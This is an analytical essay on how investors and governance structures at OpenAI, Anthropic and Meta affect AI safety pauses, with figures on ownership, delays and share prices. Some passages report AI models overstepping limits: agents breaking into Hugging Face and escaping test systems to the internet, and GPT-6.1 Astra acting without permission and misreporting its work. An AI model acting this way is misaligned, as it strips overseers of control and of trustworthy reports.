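Founder control is common at American technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg has held about 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its shares, because his special shares carry ten votes each. SpaceX gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before its listing in June 2026. One person controls the general vote at each of these companies, while at Anthropic it takes four people to control it.

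Meta's record supports the objection to founder control. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The activists might have been outvoted even without Zuckerberg's special shares, but those shares left investors asking for more caution with no realistic chance of winning.

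Zuckerberg's votes also elect Meta's entire board, so no separate body could impose a pause he opposed. Anthropic's founders elect fewer than half of the company's directors, and determined trustees might overrule them.

The Anthropic founders' position is more secure than Zuckerberg's in another respect. His votes come from shares he owns, so he loses votes as he sells them. The Class F share has no economic value, and its voting power doesn't depend on what else the founders own. Once their lock-ups end, they could sell all their ordinary shares and still direct 50.1% of the general vote. They would then have no ordinary shares that could lose value in a long pause or in an accident that wiped out the other shareholders.

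## OpenAI: investors under a nonprofit parent

OpenAI's investors have even less formal say than Anthropic's, because one owner, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors. But when an earlier board of the same nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, investors and employees, who had no vote on the matter, helped bring him back within five days.

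### The original design

Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board ran the company and owed its duty to the mission, so it had no obligation to maximise profit. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

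OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would keep anything above that. In its operating agreement, OpenAI warned investors that its mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

A cap on returns can make an investor more cautious. Suppose a fund invested $10 million with a 100-fold cap, so it can collect at most $1 billion, and its stake is now worth $900 million. The company could release a model that has a 60% chance of doubling the company's value and a 40% chance of causing an accident that wipes it out. Without the cap, the fund's stake would be worth $1.08 billion on average after the release, so the fund would favour it. With the cap, the average falls to $600 million, so the fund would rather keep what it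 has. The cap makes no difference to an investor whose stake would still be below it after doubling, as was probably true of most of OpenAI's later investors.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It had no seat on the board.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman and removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

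By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. The venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. It hadn't paid yet, and it reportedly told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its actions. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor, wrote that he wanted Altman back but would support him "in whatever he does next". Forbes reported that venture investors had discussed working with Microsoft and senior employees to reverse Altman's removal.

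On Sunday, Altman returned to the office to negotiate, but the two sides couldn't agree on a new board. The directors reportedly approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. They then appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

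On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They also claimed that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. The same day, Reuters reported that some investors were exploring whether they could sue the board.

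Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of three, with only Adam D'Angelo remaining from the old one. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat the following week, and the purchase of employees' shares went ahead in early 2024.

### A dispute over candour

The directors didn't dismiss Altman to pause a model. Shear wrote on the Monday that they hadn't removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for the new board. In its March 2024 summary of the findings, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and said it hadn't arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

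Safety played some part in the quarrel. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. But her complaint was about his honesty, and no investor had to choose between releasing a model and testing it for longer. The episode is therefore good evidence of what investors could do to the board, but very little evidence of how they would respond to a pause.

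### What each party had a right to do

| Party | Formal power over the dismissal | Practical leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit board | Could appoint and dismiss the chief executive | Very little once nearly all the staff threatened to leave |
| Microsoft | None | Supplied the computers, had a licence to OpenAI's technology and could hire the staff |
| Thrive Capital | None | Could decline to buy employees' shares |
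| Khosla Ventures | None | Could finance a new company for Altman |
| Employees | None | Could resign together |

Investors had leverage mainly through the employees. An engineer with $2 million of shares, for example, expected to sell some to Thrive and would lose that chance if Thrive withdrew, which was a reason to want Altman back. Quitting in protest would normally have been risky, but Microsoft's offer meant that the engineer could leave on Monday and still have a job. This made the threat to resign believable, even though few employees may have wanted to work at Microsoft.

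The directors could lawfully have refused to give in. The nonprofit would then have controlled a company with valuable models and almost nobody to run them. That probably wouldn't have made AI safer, since the same people would have continued their work at Microsoft, under a board without the nonprofit's mission.

### Whether the investors acted together

The available evidence suggests that investors acted more as a bloc than as rivals. Microsoft, Thrive and Khosla all wanted Altman back, and no investor is known to have publicly supported the directors. If the Forbes report is right, some investors also coordinated.

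The investors would probably have split if the negotiations had failed. Microsoft would have lost much of the value of its OpenAI stake, but it would have gained the staff and kept its licence to the technology. Thrive and Khosla Ventures would have owned part of a company that had lost its staff. Khosla's promise to support Altman's next venture could have given him a share in a new company, but not if Altman stayed at Microsoft. Nadella's offer therefore helped the other investors as a threat, but it would have hurt them badly if Altman and the staff had accepted it. Nadella said publicly that he was happy to work with Altman at either company.

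A safety pause would be much less likely to unite investors than the dismissal, which threatened to destroy everyone's stake within a week. A delay of a few months would cost each investor a different amount and might even benefit some.

### The October 2025 recapitalisation

Altman's dismissal and return led OpenAI to try to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Some investors had made their funding conditional on a change in structure, and OpenAI at first proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business.

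The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had authority over the plan because they supervise charities. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in April 2025 to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

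By then OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had pressed for this together with Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he wouldn't oppose the final plan in court.

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on October 28, 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), and investors exchanged their capped claims for shares with no limit on returns. Removing the cap gave investors more to gain from a risky release, although the change would have mattered only to those near their caps.

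| Holder | October 2025 | After the March 2026 funding round (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% | About 23% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | About 22% |
| SoftBank | Included below | About 13% |
| Amazon | None | About 6% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | About 36% |

The estimate of the Foundation's stake comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned against the restructuring. If all $122 billion raised in March paid for new shares at a valuation of $852 billion, existing holders kept about 86% of the company, and the Foundation's 26% became 22.3%. The same calculation gives Microsoft's figure. The Amazon and SoftBank figures include shares they paid for later in the year. OpenAI has since been raising more money, which would reduce all these percentages slightly.

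The Foundation's power over directors comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, so its control doesn't fall with its ownership percentage. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors while the Foundation holds those shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors.

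The agreement gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but doesn't use that word for its power to remove them, so other shareholders may also have a right to remove directors. Even if they do, the Foundation would choose the replacement for any director whom investors removed for supporting a pause.

### When directors may weigh only the mission

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the company's agreement with the California Attorney General. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance the two.

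Suppose OpenAI's board delays a model for six months because the model can help people make weapons, and the delay loses investors $40 billion. The directors must not consider that loss. If they delay the same model because it is too expensive to run, the ordinary balancing rule applies and they must weigh the loss against other interests. Anthropic's directors would have to balance investors' interests against others in both cases.

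An investor who dislikes a delay therefore has a reason to argue that it isn't about safety. That argument would be difficult if the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had ordered the delay, because the rule expressly covers the committee's decisions, and easier if management had acted alone. OpenAI hasn't published how it decides what counts as a safety or security issue.

The rule limits the reasons directors may give, but it doesn't require them to be cautious. A director who thinks a less careful competitor will otherwise take the lead can vote for an early release on the ground that it serves the mission. Directors might also argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to pay for safety research. Both arguments are about the mission, but they support what an impatient investor wants.

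The Foundation's own wealth makes this harder to police. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, a delay that took 3% off OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $8 billion. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss could equal several years of grants. A director might sincerely believe that fewer grants for medical research would harm humanity. But the Foundation is also a stockholder, and the rule forbids directors from considering stockholders' financial interests. No court is known to have decided how to separate that concern for humanity from the Foundation's financial interest.

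### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board, so the company's directors don't control it. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI promised California it would sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

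The committee has explicit power to halt releases, but a pause can also mean stopping training or internal use. The committee's general oversight covers development, and the approval right may let it stop a training run. Outsiders can't be sure because OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. He can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings as an observer and gets the same information as its directors. In May 2026 he testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain.

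Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the nonprofit has delayed OpenAI's products for safety. He didn't publicly name the models or say how long the delays lasted, so outsiders can't work out what they cost. He also didn't say whether any investor knew. If investors learned of the delays only afterward, their lack of pushback reveals little about their attitude.

### Microsoft's rights since 2023

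Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress. Competition regulators were examining the partnership at the time. Microsoft has had no publicly known seat since.

Its contracts gave it more influence than the seat had. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to the recapitalisation, because Microsoft had to exchange its old profit rights for shares. The two companies announced the new terms in October 2025:

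| Subject | Terms announced in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology until 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to safety measures |
| Declaring AGI | An independent panel must verify OpenAI's claim |
| Cloud purchases | OpenAI commits to buy $250 billion of services but can choose other suppliers for new capacity |
| Sales through the API, which lets other software use the models | Only on Microsoft's cloud until the panel verifies AGI |
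| Microsoft's own research | Microsoft can pursue AGI alone or with others |

The sales restriction has loosened since then. In December 2026 EconoTimes reported that OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.2 Cyber on its own platform and on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock on the same day. Microsoft therefore can't keep a model from OpenAI's cloud customers by refusing to sell it.

None of the announced terms gives Microsoft a veto over a release or a pause. The contracts may contain rights that the companies didn't announce.

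### Microsoft wants to wait and a fund wants to ship

Suppose OpenAI finishes a model in March 2027, and the SSC blocks its release for two months of extra testing. Microsoft supports the delay. A late-stage fund, which bought $2 billion of shares in the March 2026 round, wants the model released immediately. The fund, the disagreement and the accident risks are invented.

The table uses the earlier formula for valuing a delay, the estimated ownership shares and a $1.25 trillion valuation. In this scenario, the delay cuts the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, and rivals take 1% of OpenAI's value. An accident would wipe out the fund's stake and cost Microsoft $400 billion, including damage to its cloud business.

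| | Microsoft | Late-stage fund |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $289 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Discount rate | 5% | 25% |
| Cost of the delay | $5.3 billion | $150 million |
| Expected accident loss avoided | $8 billion | $60 million |
| Net result | +$2.7 billion | −$90 million |

Both investors have good financial reasons for their positions, but the SSC may not consider them. The SSC's decision stops the release, and Microsoft's support adds nothing to the committee's formal authority.

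The fund could complain to OpenAI's directors, but they would have to consider only the mission, and releasing the model anyway would break the promised contract with the SSC. The fund couldn't elect new directors. If it sued, it would have to explain why the directors should have considered its $90 million when the charter forbids them to. Its best remaining option might be to refuse to join the next funding round, which would matter only if OpenAI couldn't easily find another investor.

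The fund's complaint would have more force if the Foundation's board agreed with it. The SSC is a committee of that board, and the California agreement doesn't prevent the full board from changing the committee's members, as long as the chair isn't a director of the company. The board can also reduce the committee's authority if it gives the attorney general advance notice, but the agreement doesn't require the attorney general's consent.

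If the SSC approves the model after two months but Microsoft wants two more, Microsoft can't stop OpenAI either. It can decline to put the model in its own products, and it might argue publicly for a longer delay. It could also threaten to withhold computing power, but carrying out the threat would risk breaking its contract and losing a customer that has promised to spend $250 billion.

If the SSC blocked a model that Microsoft wanted, Microsoft might try to use the model under its licence. The committee has authority over OpenAI and the companies OpenAI controls, but not over Microsoft. The public terms don't make clear whether Microsoft could use a model that OpenAI had built but withheld.

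In 2024 the New York Times reported an allegation that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, through Bing, before a joint OpenAI–Microsoft safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that it had run small tests without the board's prior review. The tests began before OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee existed, but they show that a strategic investor may be able to deploy a developer's model as well as sell computers to the developer.

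### The same directors on both boards

Critics of the restructuring doubt that the Foundation will use its powers against the company, because mostly the same people run both. In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so if they used the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors, they would mostly be dismissing themselves.

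OpenAI had promised that at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. Its first new directors that year, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, did not fulfill that promise because they joined both the Foundation's board and the company's in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who worked on AI at a US government standards agency, to its board. He joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. If nobody else has joined or left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board as well.

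Commercial ties add to the concern. Not For Private Gain reported that six of the ten directors in September had business links to OpenAI or its market. Vélez and Vince run companies that buy OpenAI's services. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is also a major customer. Their companies might lose early access to a model if the SSC delayed it, but they could also suffer if OpenAI sold them an unsafe one.

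The Foundation also seems to lack staff to check what the company tells it. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the critics found no sign that any of them worked on oversight. The SSC's members are all part-time. In testimony that spring, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety". After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the critics couldn't determine whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from the company's test systems.

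Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony about formal delay requests weakens that claim. In its first assessment, in November 2025, the Not For Private Gain coalition welcomed the mission-only rule as a "critical foundational requirement" but still regarded the restructuring as a loss for the public.

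Some overlap has advantages. Directors who sit on the company's board learn about its products early, and the nonprofit's board suffered badly in 2023 from having little support inside the company. The mission-only rule also applies to the shared directors when they act for the company. But if the nine agreed that the SSC was being too cautious, its two independent members would have few allies. The structure would work better if the Foundation gave the SSC its own technical staff and more directors without ties to the company.

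### Musk's lawsuits

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission in court. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a money-making business. Microsoft was also a defendant. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

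Musk's claims were out of time, so the jury never considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and its verdict didn't establish that OpenAI had kept its promises. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that the jury also didn't consider whether Microsoft had helped with any breach.

Other parts of the case were still open in the latest detailed account, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once, but the judge hadn't yet granted it. Musk and his AI company xAI also accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, partly by limiting OpenAI investors' freedom to invest in competitors. The judge doubted those claims, citing "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments and appointed a mediator in July.

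If OpenAI kept some investors from also owning stakes in its rivals, as claimed, those investors would have more reason to oppose a pause at OpenAI alone. But Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which are among OpenAI's largest investors, all own parts of Anthropic too.

A separate case in Texas concerns ChatGPT's place on Apple's iPhone. Apple settled in September 2026. A jury trial against OpenAI is due to begin on March 15, 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). A large damages award could reduce the value of OpenAI's shares, but the case isn't about the nonprofit's control or about safety.

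### What state officials can enforce

With Musk defeated, the attorneys general of Delaware and California are the most credible outside enforcers of OpenAI's commitments. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent.

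The officials can also monitor OpenAI. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a significant reduction in its Class N rights. California can hire experts to review such a transaction and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation.

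These powers address part of the critics' case. An attorney general could easily prove that the Foundation had failed to appoint a second independent director, or that the company had released a model the SSC had formally blocked. It would be much harder to prove that directors who approved a release had secretly considered investors' profits, because they could nearly always give a mission-related reason. The agreement also lists no fines for breaking it, so a court would have to decide on the remedy.

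Oversight may also come too late, since an attorney general who meets the company once a quarter may hear about a rushed release after customers are already using the model. The officials can protect the company's structure better than they can judge an individual model. Critics quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) thought the deal had many gaps, and OpenAI didn't answer questions about safeguards for the Foundation's independence.

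A stock-market listing would test that protection. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In November, Brockman said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027 (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*). No public version of the prospectus had appeared by early December, so prospective shareholders couldn't yet see whether the Class N rights and the SSC's contract would continue unchanged.

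If OpenAI wanted to give new shareholders a vote on directors, it would generally need the Foundation's written approval. If the change materially reduced the Foundation's existing rights, OpenAI would also have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. The attorney general could use that time to ask a court to intervene, but the nine directors who sit on both boards would already have had the chance to refuse the change.

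## What investors did when developers paused in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back AI work in 2026. Many people expect investors to undermine AI safety by preventing pauses, reasoning that pauses cost investors money and that investors can and do stop them. Events at the three companies make it possible to check each part of this argument.

### The pauses and staged releases

Several of these decisions affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results.

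| Date in 2026 | What the developer held back | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic: the full version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model | No end date given | To be "deliberately more conservative" |
| July | OpenAI: staff access to a model built for long tasks | Not published | Failures that its tests had missed |
| July–August | OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible cyber capabilities |
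| Until August 28 | OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Not published | The same |
| August–September | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, then only its advanced cyber functions | Several weeks, with no end date for the cyber limits | Risk of serious cyberattacks |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Alignment and security |
| By mid-September | Meta: a model in its Muse series | Not published | Safety and security |
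| September 20–October 1 | OpenAI: training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| September 28 | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | It overstepped its instructions and misreported its work |

The July decision applied only to internal use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a small group of staff had been using the model when it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught.

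The August training pause was also fairly narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and working on products for customers. OpenAI was already slowing down in other ways. At a security conference that month, a member of its technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

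OpenAI released Astra in stages. On August 7 it said it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra had them. It released the model two days later but, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give other defenders access later.

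The September pause was broader because it covered internal use as well as training. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's investors may have known that the pause had ended before the public did.

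OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a cancellation than a pause, although the company plans to train Astra's base model further for later versions of GPT-6. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks, but that it took actions without permission and didn't tell users clearly what it had done. These safety failures also make a product worse, so OpenAI might have dropped the model even if it had cared only about sales.

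On August 14, Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. On August 31, it disclosed in a post about improving its alignment and security that it had halted the evaluations and RL environments in the table. Meta's delay became public in September, when Mark Zuckerberg cited it while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported.

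No outside investor is on record as supporting or opposing any of these decisions. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed publicly in September, but about how fast the whole industry should move. Zuckerberg, who has the most votes of any Meta shareholder, publicly defended the company's delay.

### What the pauses cost

None of the three developers has said how much revenue it lost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that tighter security meant "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only number it gives is for the company's new monitoring system, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors and will continue to do so long after the pause.

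The formula for valuing a delay gives a rough cost for the 11-day pause. If the pause delayed all of OpenAI's future earnings by 11 days and rivals took none of them, an investor who discounts at 25% a year would lose about 0.75% of the value of its stake, and one who discounts at 5% would lose about 0.15%. For the late-stage fund in the previous section, which holds $2.9 billion of OpenAI shares, the loss at 25% would be about $22 million.

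The real loss from waiting was probably smaller, because ChatGPT and the older models kept earning money. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected a wider pause in developing new models to have a similarly small effect. "There's not going to be a material slowdown," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). The loss could be larger, though, if customers left for rivals during the pause and didn't return.

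Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI much more. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the news came out on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. Customers who wanted a new model could therefore get one from a competitor. A successful October release might have made up part of OpenAI's reported revenue shortfall in the fourth quarter, but a model that misreports its own work might not have been successful.

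Developers can also lose customers by talking about slowing down, before any work stops. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges had worried some start-ups that build on their models.

The first premise is therefore true, but the two pauses of known length were so short that most investors would barely notice the cost. Investors would have much more reason to object to a six-month pause, which no leading developer is known to have attempted in 2026.

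### The fall in AI shares in September

Dario Amodei published his essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown on Saturday, September 12, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him over the weekend. Stock markets reacted on Monday. The index figures below come from RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026), and the company figures from the Los Angeles Times and The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

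| Index or company | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% |
| NYSE Arca Computer Hardware Index | −4.8% |
| Dow Jones U.S. Software Index | +3.3% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| Intel | −6% |
| Micron | About −5% |
| AMD | −4% |
| Nvidia | −3.3% |

Investors had other bad news that day besides Amodei's essay. Oil prices jumped after a drone attack in Saudi Arabia, and the interest rate on ten-year US government debt touched 5% for the first time since 2023, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026). Higher interest rates normally hurt both software and chip shares, but software shares rose sharply. The calls for a slowdown better explain that difference, because many software companies fear that AI will replace their products, and slower progress would give them more time.

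The people who sold chip shares that Monday mostly didn't own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither company had listed. They were estimating how many chips and data centres the developers would buy, so the fall is weak evidence of what the developers' own investors thought of a pause. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, asked in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) who would pay for all the infrastructure if the AI race slowed.

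Some of that lost demand is a saving for a developer's owners. If Anthropic decided not to order $10 billion of extra computing power, its suppliers would lose $10 billion of sales, but Anthropic would keep the money. Its owners would lose only if the computing power would have earned more than it cost.

Amazon, which held large stakes in both developers, is the closest thing to a listed owner. Its shares fell more than 1.4% in early trading, but so did those of Meta, which isn't known to own any of either company. The fall in Amazon's price therefore isn't good evidence of how Amazon viewed its AI stakes. Nvidia's management may not have shared its shareholders' alarm, because on the same day the company was reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*.

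The alarm had faded by September 21, when chip shares led the Nasdaq to a record close, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026). This doesn't prove that investors had stopped worrying about a slowdown, because oil prices and interest rates had also fallen. Investors may also have decided that a slowdown wouldn't happen.

### OpenAI asks for money during a pause

OpenAI's fundraising that autumn is a better test of what its investors thought. In the last week of September, the public learned that OpenAI had stopped training its best models and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 29, with the pause still in force, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In March investors had valued it at $852 billion.

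OpenAI's valuation had fallen to $1.25 trillion by November, still 47% above its March level. Investors were lowering their estimates for Anthropic at the same time, and by more. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. By early November, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Investors may have marked OpenAI down for its safety problems, but a general fall in technology shares explains both declines better than OpenAI's pauses do.

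OpenAI also told prospective investors that its growth had sped up after it launched Astra, the model it had held back in August, and that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. Despite the delay of a few weeks, Astra had evidently become one of OpenAI's main arguments for a higher valuation.

Delaying the listing may have pleased some investors. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) explained that investors like companies to stay private for longer because they can buy in before the public does. That applies to investors who still want to buy, but an early fund waiting to sell its shares would feel differently. Marketplace quoted nobody it identified as an existing OpenAI shareholder.

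### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's prospective shareholders bargained hard before its November listing, for reasons that reportedly had little to do with safety. At a meeting on October 14, Anthropic told them that third-quarter revenue had risen 45%, after more than doubling the quarter before. Some were disappointed by the slower growth and began to discuss a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*.

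Three weeks later, some investors doubted that the listing could go ahead that month. Technology shares had fallen steeply, and voters in many states had backed limits on data centres. Wang, Hu and Vinn report in *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* that investors also knew Anthropic needed capital, and that they wanted a lower share price in return for providing it. Neither article mentions a complaint about pauses, although Amodei's essay had been public since September.

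Demand was very strong. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but it sold 980 million at $83. Orders came to six or seven times the shares available. The shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq each fell more than 2%, Gulf News reported. They closed at $97.17, well above the $79 that the research firm PitchBook had estimated they were worth, according to The National.

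Early investors didn't rush to sell. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the venture firms Bessemer, Menlo and Accel planned to buy more shares in the offering. The seven founders each sold about 3.38 million shares, worth $280 million. Their sales account for all the existing shares sold in the offering, so no venture fund sold any. The funds may not have been allowed to sell, but a fund desperate for cash wouldn't have planned to increase its stake.

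### Tolerance or disbelief

Strong demand for Anthropic's shares could mean that investors accept pauses in order to own part of a careful developer, or that they don't expect Anthropic to pause for long. The difference matters for safety, because investors who don't expect a long pause might oppose one if it happened.

When the possible pause is short, the price alone doesn't show which explanation is right. For a buyer who discounts at 10% a year and expects rivals to take 3% of Anthropic's value during a six-month pause, such a pause would reduce the value of an $83 share by about $6.40. If that buyer saw a 10% chance of the pause, they would pay only 64 cents less per share. Anthropic's share price moved by far more than that on its first day of trading, for no obvious reason.

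A long slowdown should be easier to see in the share price. Amodei has argued for gaining "an extra year or two". If the whole industry slowed and Anthropic's earnings all arrived two years late, the same share would lose about $15. A buyer who gave this an even chance would pay about $7.50 less, which is more than the $5 by which Anthropic exceeded the top of its range. This estimate overstates the loss because existing products would keep selling, and it ignores the benefit of avoiding an accident. Still, buyers who paid $83 or more probably didn't think a two-year delay was likely.

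Other signs also suggest that investors didn't believe Anthropic would slow down. A buyer could have concluded from the prospectus, as Mowshowitz did, that it wouldn't do so alone. Amodei promised to take as long as necessary only on listing day, after buyers in the offering had committed their money.

Many buyers may not have considered pauses, because index funds buy whatever is in their index. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* reports that the analytics firm Intropic estimated index funds would account for about 28% of the shares offered. Other investors commonly order more shares than they want because they expect to receive only some of them, so orders worth six times the offering don't mean that investors wanted six times as many shares as were offered.

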